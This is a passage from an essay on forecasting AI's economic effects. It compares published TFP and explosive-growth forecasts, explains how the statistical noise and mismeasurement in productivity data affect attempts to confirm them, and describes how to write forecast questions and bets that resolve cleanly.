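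GDP growth could stay moderate even after full automation. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, the economist Philip Trammell explains that real GDP growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose automated goods grow by 30% a year and everything else by 1%. If people spend half their money on the automated goods, GDP grows by 15.5%. If those goods become so cheap that they take only a tenth of spending, GDP grows by 3.9%, even though their quantity still grows by 30%. Trammell does not consider this a very strong reason to expect slow growth under full automation. But a forecast that AI will push GDP growth past some threshold depends partly on what people will want to buy.

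### One formula, very different forecasts

Published forecasts for the next decade range from almost no effect to growth of 30% a year. Much of the disagreement comes from inputs, as two estimates made with one formula show. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares work by Daron Acemoglu with work by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, all from 2024, and adds a 2026 study by Anton Korinek, Jones and colleagues that uses a similar formula:

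TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks AI could do × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, Jones and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 55% (0.8 as a logarithm) |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
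| Total TFP gain | 0.66% over 10 years | 6.8% over 10 years | 13.4% over 6 years |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 2.10 points |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's because they assume three times as many suitable tasks, 2.2 times the share worth automating and 1.5 times the saving, and these factors multiply. AI Frontiers attributes Acemoglu's low figures to his distinction between easy tasks, where anyone can check the result, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. Korinek instead treats difficulty as continuous and expects AI to keep progressing to harder tasks.

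Productivity data would take longer to confirm the forecasts of smaller gains. If the trend is known and annual growth has noise of one percentage point, average growth over n years has a standard error of 1/√n points. A gain of 2.1 points would exceed twice the standard error within a year, and a gain of 0.68 points would do so after about nine years. If the national accounts missed half of the 0.68 points, confirmation would take about 35 years. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take about 800 years, so the data could not distinguish that gain from zero within a lifetime.

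The weak figure for 2026 therefore counts against the extreme scenario if its gains were expected to arrive evenly from the start, but it doesn't help forecasters choose between the other two. They can learn more from the inputs, such as whether firms find it profitable to automate a quarter or half of the tasks that AI can do.

### The dispute over explosive growth

Ben Moll and Alex Imas think AI's capabilities will keep growing explosively but the economy will not. Their *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) calls growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggests 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking first about how wealthy the population will be. Doubling the economy in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, while a tenfold increase takes 16.6%. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling by the fifteenth would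 take about 6% a year for the other ten.

They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion, because automation replaces labour, which is scarce, with capital, which people can keep producing. But they argue that double-digit growth would need all of the following:

- fast automation across the whole economy;
- continued high spending on the things that AI automates;
- buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest in producing it;
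- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value;
- explosive technological progress, because AI automates research.

The five conditions are linked, because AI that could automate research would also make it easier to automate everything else. The chance that all five hold could therefore be much higher than the 8% or so it would be if each had an independent 60% chance.

Models that produce explosive growth rely mainly on AI workers that firms can copy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three causes of such growth: an AI labour force that can expand with investment, so that output grows more than proportionally to inputs; the speed of that expansion; and a large rise in output from automating many tasks quickly. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out a tenfold acceleration in growth.

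In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% a year requires automating closer to 50–70% of them. Under the simple weak-link formula, automating 30% of tasks raises output by 43%, which is about 20% a year if it happens in two years but only 3.6% a year if it takes ten. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly AI will automate tasks.

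In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to come slowly, because they think human and organisational change will limit the pace more than capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity. Their view is consistent with rapid progress in AI and a weak productivity figure in the same year.

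The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo now belongs, expects the fast version. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

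Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so their conclusion depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for a single company.

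Productivity statistics would barely show this acceleration. On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, American model training was worth under 0.4% of GDP in 2025. If that work became 1.7 times as productive, true output would see a one-time rise of less than 0.3%, and the statistics would miss most of it because they value the work at cost. The group uses other evidence. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two measures to METR's time horizons: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, which they prefer, and revenue.

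Economists as a group are closer to Moll and Imas. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists expect much better AI by 2030 but growth close to historical trends. They give a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they think could greatly raise GDP growth.

Few of these authors say exactly what the official statistics should show, but their arguments imply something like this:

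| Forecast | What the statistics should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | No visible change in TFP growth | TFP growth a full point above trend for several years |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth about 0.7 points higher, less anything hidden | No rise after ten years or more |
| Moll and Imas | Growth rising gradually, perhaps to 4–5% | A year of growth above 10% |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Gains that arrive years after the capabilities, as organisations change | Rapid gains in hospitals and schools soon after new models appear |
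| Epoch AI | Little at first, then 5%, 10% and 20% in quick succession | AI doing a third of all tasks while growth stays near 2% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Possibly nothing before AI research is fully automatic | No superhuman AI researcher by about 2029, without a deliberate slowdown |

Published growth of 2.1% in 2026 is compatible with every row.

### Writing a question that survives bad measurement

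A forecast is easier to check if the forecaster writes down in advance what would settle it. Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill did this with three other people in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026). MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%.

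The terms deal with most problems that official data can cause:

- They name a single BEA series, and an arbiter decides if BEA abandons it.
- Growth counts only from the highest level reached at least a year before. If output per person fell by 10% and then recovered, it would rise by 11% from the bottom but by nothing from the peak.
- The first BEA release that shows a qualifying quarter settles the bet. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, BEA's third estimate for that quarter decides.
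- Later revisions do not reopen the bet.
- Only human beings count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

A 15% threshold is so high that a measurement gap of less than one point could rarely change the result, but questions about smaller gains need more care. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI is adding 0.2 or 2 points to annual productivity growth over the five years to the end of 2031. If half a point of the larger gain goes unmeasured, published growth should average 1.7% or 3.0%. A threshold of 2.4%, near the middle, separates the two fairly well. With independent yearly noise of one point, average growth would reach it about 6% of the time with the small gain and 91% of the time with the large one. Even if 0.85 points went unmeasured, growth with the large gain would still reach it 71% of the time. At a threshold of 3.5%, growth would usually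 fall short even with the large gain, because of the unmeasured half point.

Because accounting rules change, a forecasting question should specify the data vintage, meaning which release the numbers come from. For example, when BEA adds in-house data to GDP in 2028, the level will rise by roughly 3%. Comparing 2031 GDP from the new accounts with 2026 GDP from the old ones would add about three points of growth that never happened. Both numbers should come from the same release, with earlier years revised to match. If the agency has not revised those years, the question should say whose estimate of the jump to subtract.

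A question about transformative AI also needs a condition that does not depend on GDP growth, in case Kokotajlo is right or spending moves away from what AI produces. One option is a fall of ten percentage points within three years in the share of people aged 25 to 54 in paid work, while real GDP per person stays at or above its previous peak. The GDP clause only excludes recessions, so small errors in measured growth would not matter much. Forecasters would do better to ask about this separately than to combine it with a growth threshold. A question that either condition could satisfy is more likely to resolve yes, but a yes would not show which kind of change had occurred.

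A forecaster who blames a weak productivity figure on a J-curve should write a separate forecast question about it, with a date by which published growth must recover. In the earlier example, published TFP growth was 0.5 points too low and later 0.3 points too high, so it should rise by 0.8 points even if true growth stays the same. The question could require average growth in the San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted series to be at least half a point higher in 2031–2033 than in 2024–2026. Three-year averages are still noisy, and the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the question should also cover whether surveys found the training and reorganisation that supposedly caused the dip.

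Forecasters should also choose their scoring method before they see the results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with the scenario their group had published the year before. Progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged by category and 75% when averaged across individual predictions, and the median was 84%. They explained why they preferred the 65% figure, but a forecaster with more to gain from a higher one could have chosen it after seeing the results.

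### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to use mismeasurement to discount weak productivity figures but not strong ones. If the accounts hide half a point of a large gain, forecasters should expect lower published growth from such a gain, and a high figure is weaker evidence for it. Published growth of 4% next year, for example, would favour the large gain by 12 to 1 if nothing were hidden, but by only 8.5 to 1 if half a point were.

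According to an article in the IMF's magazine (March 2026), GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they include huge capital spending, and understate its wider effects. A forecaster who adds hidden gains without first removing data-centre construction corrects only the understatement.

Confusing levels with growth rates can greatly distort a comparison. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71%, which is a total for ten years, and Korinek's scenario of 18% a year. Acemoglu's figure works out to 0.07 points a year, so the real difference is more than 200-fold.

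If a forecast made strong growth more likely, weak growth has to count against it, even if only by 1.4 to 1. The same article is therefore too generous to forecasts of large gains when it says of the missing gains that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". A ratio close to one leaves the earlier forecast largely in place, but it does not support hidden gains.

People also count the same evidence more than once. A weak productivity release, a newspaper article about it and an economist's comment on the article are one observation. A first estimate and its revision are also one observation, so the revised number should replace the original.

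Finally, forecasters sometimes give full weight both to gains that the statistics miss and to gains that haven't arrived yet. Someone who says that most of the gains are still to come can't also add 0.85 points to this year's growth for unmeasured gains.
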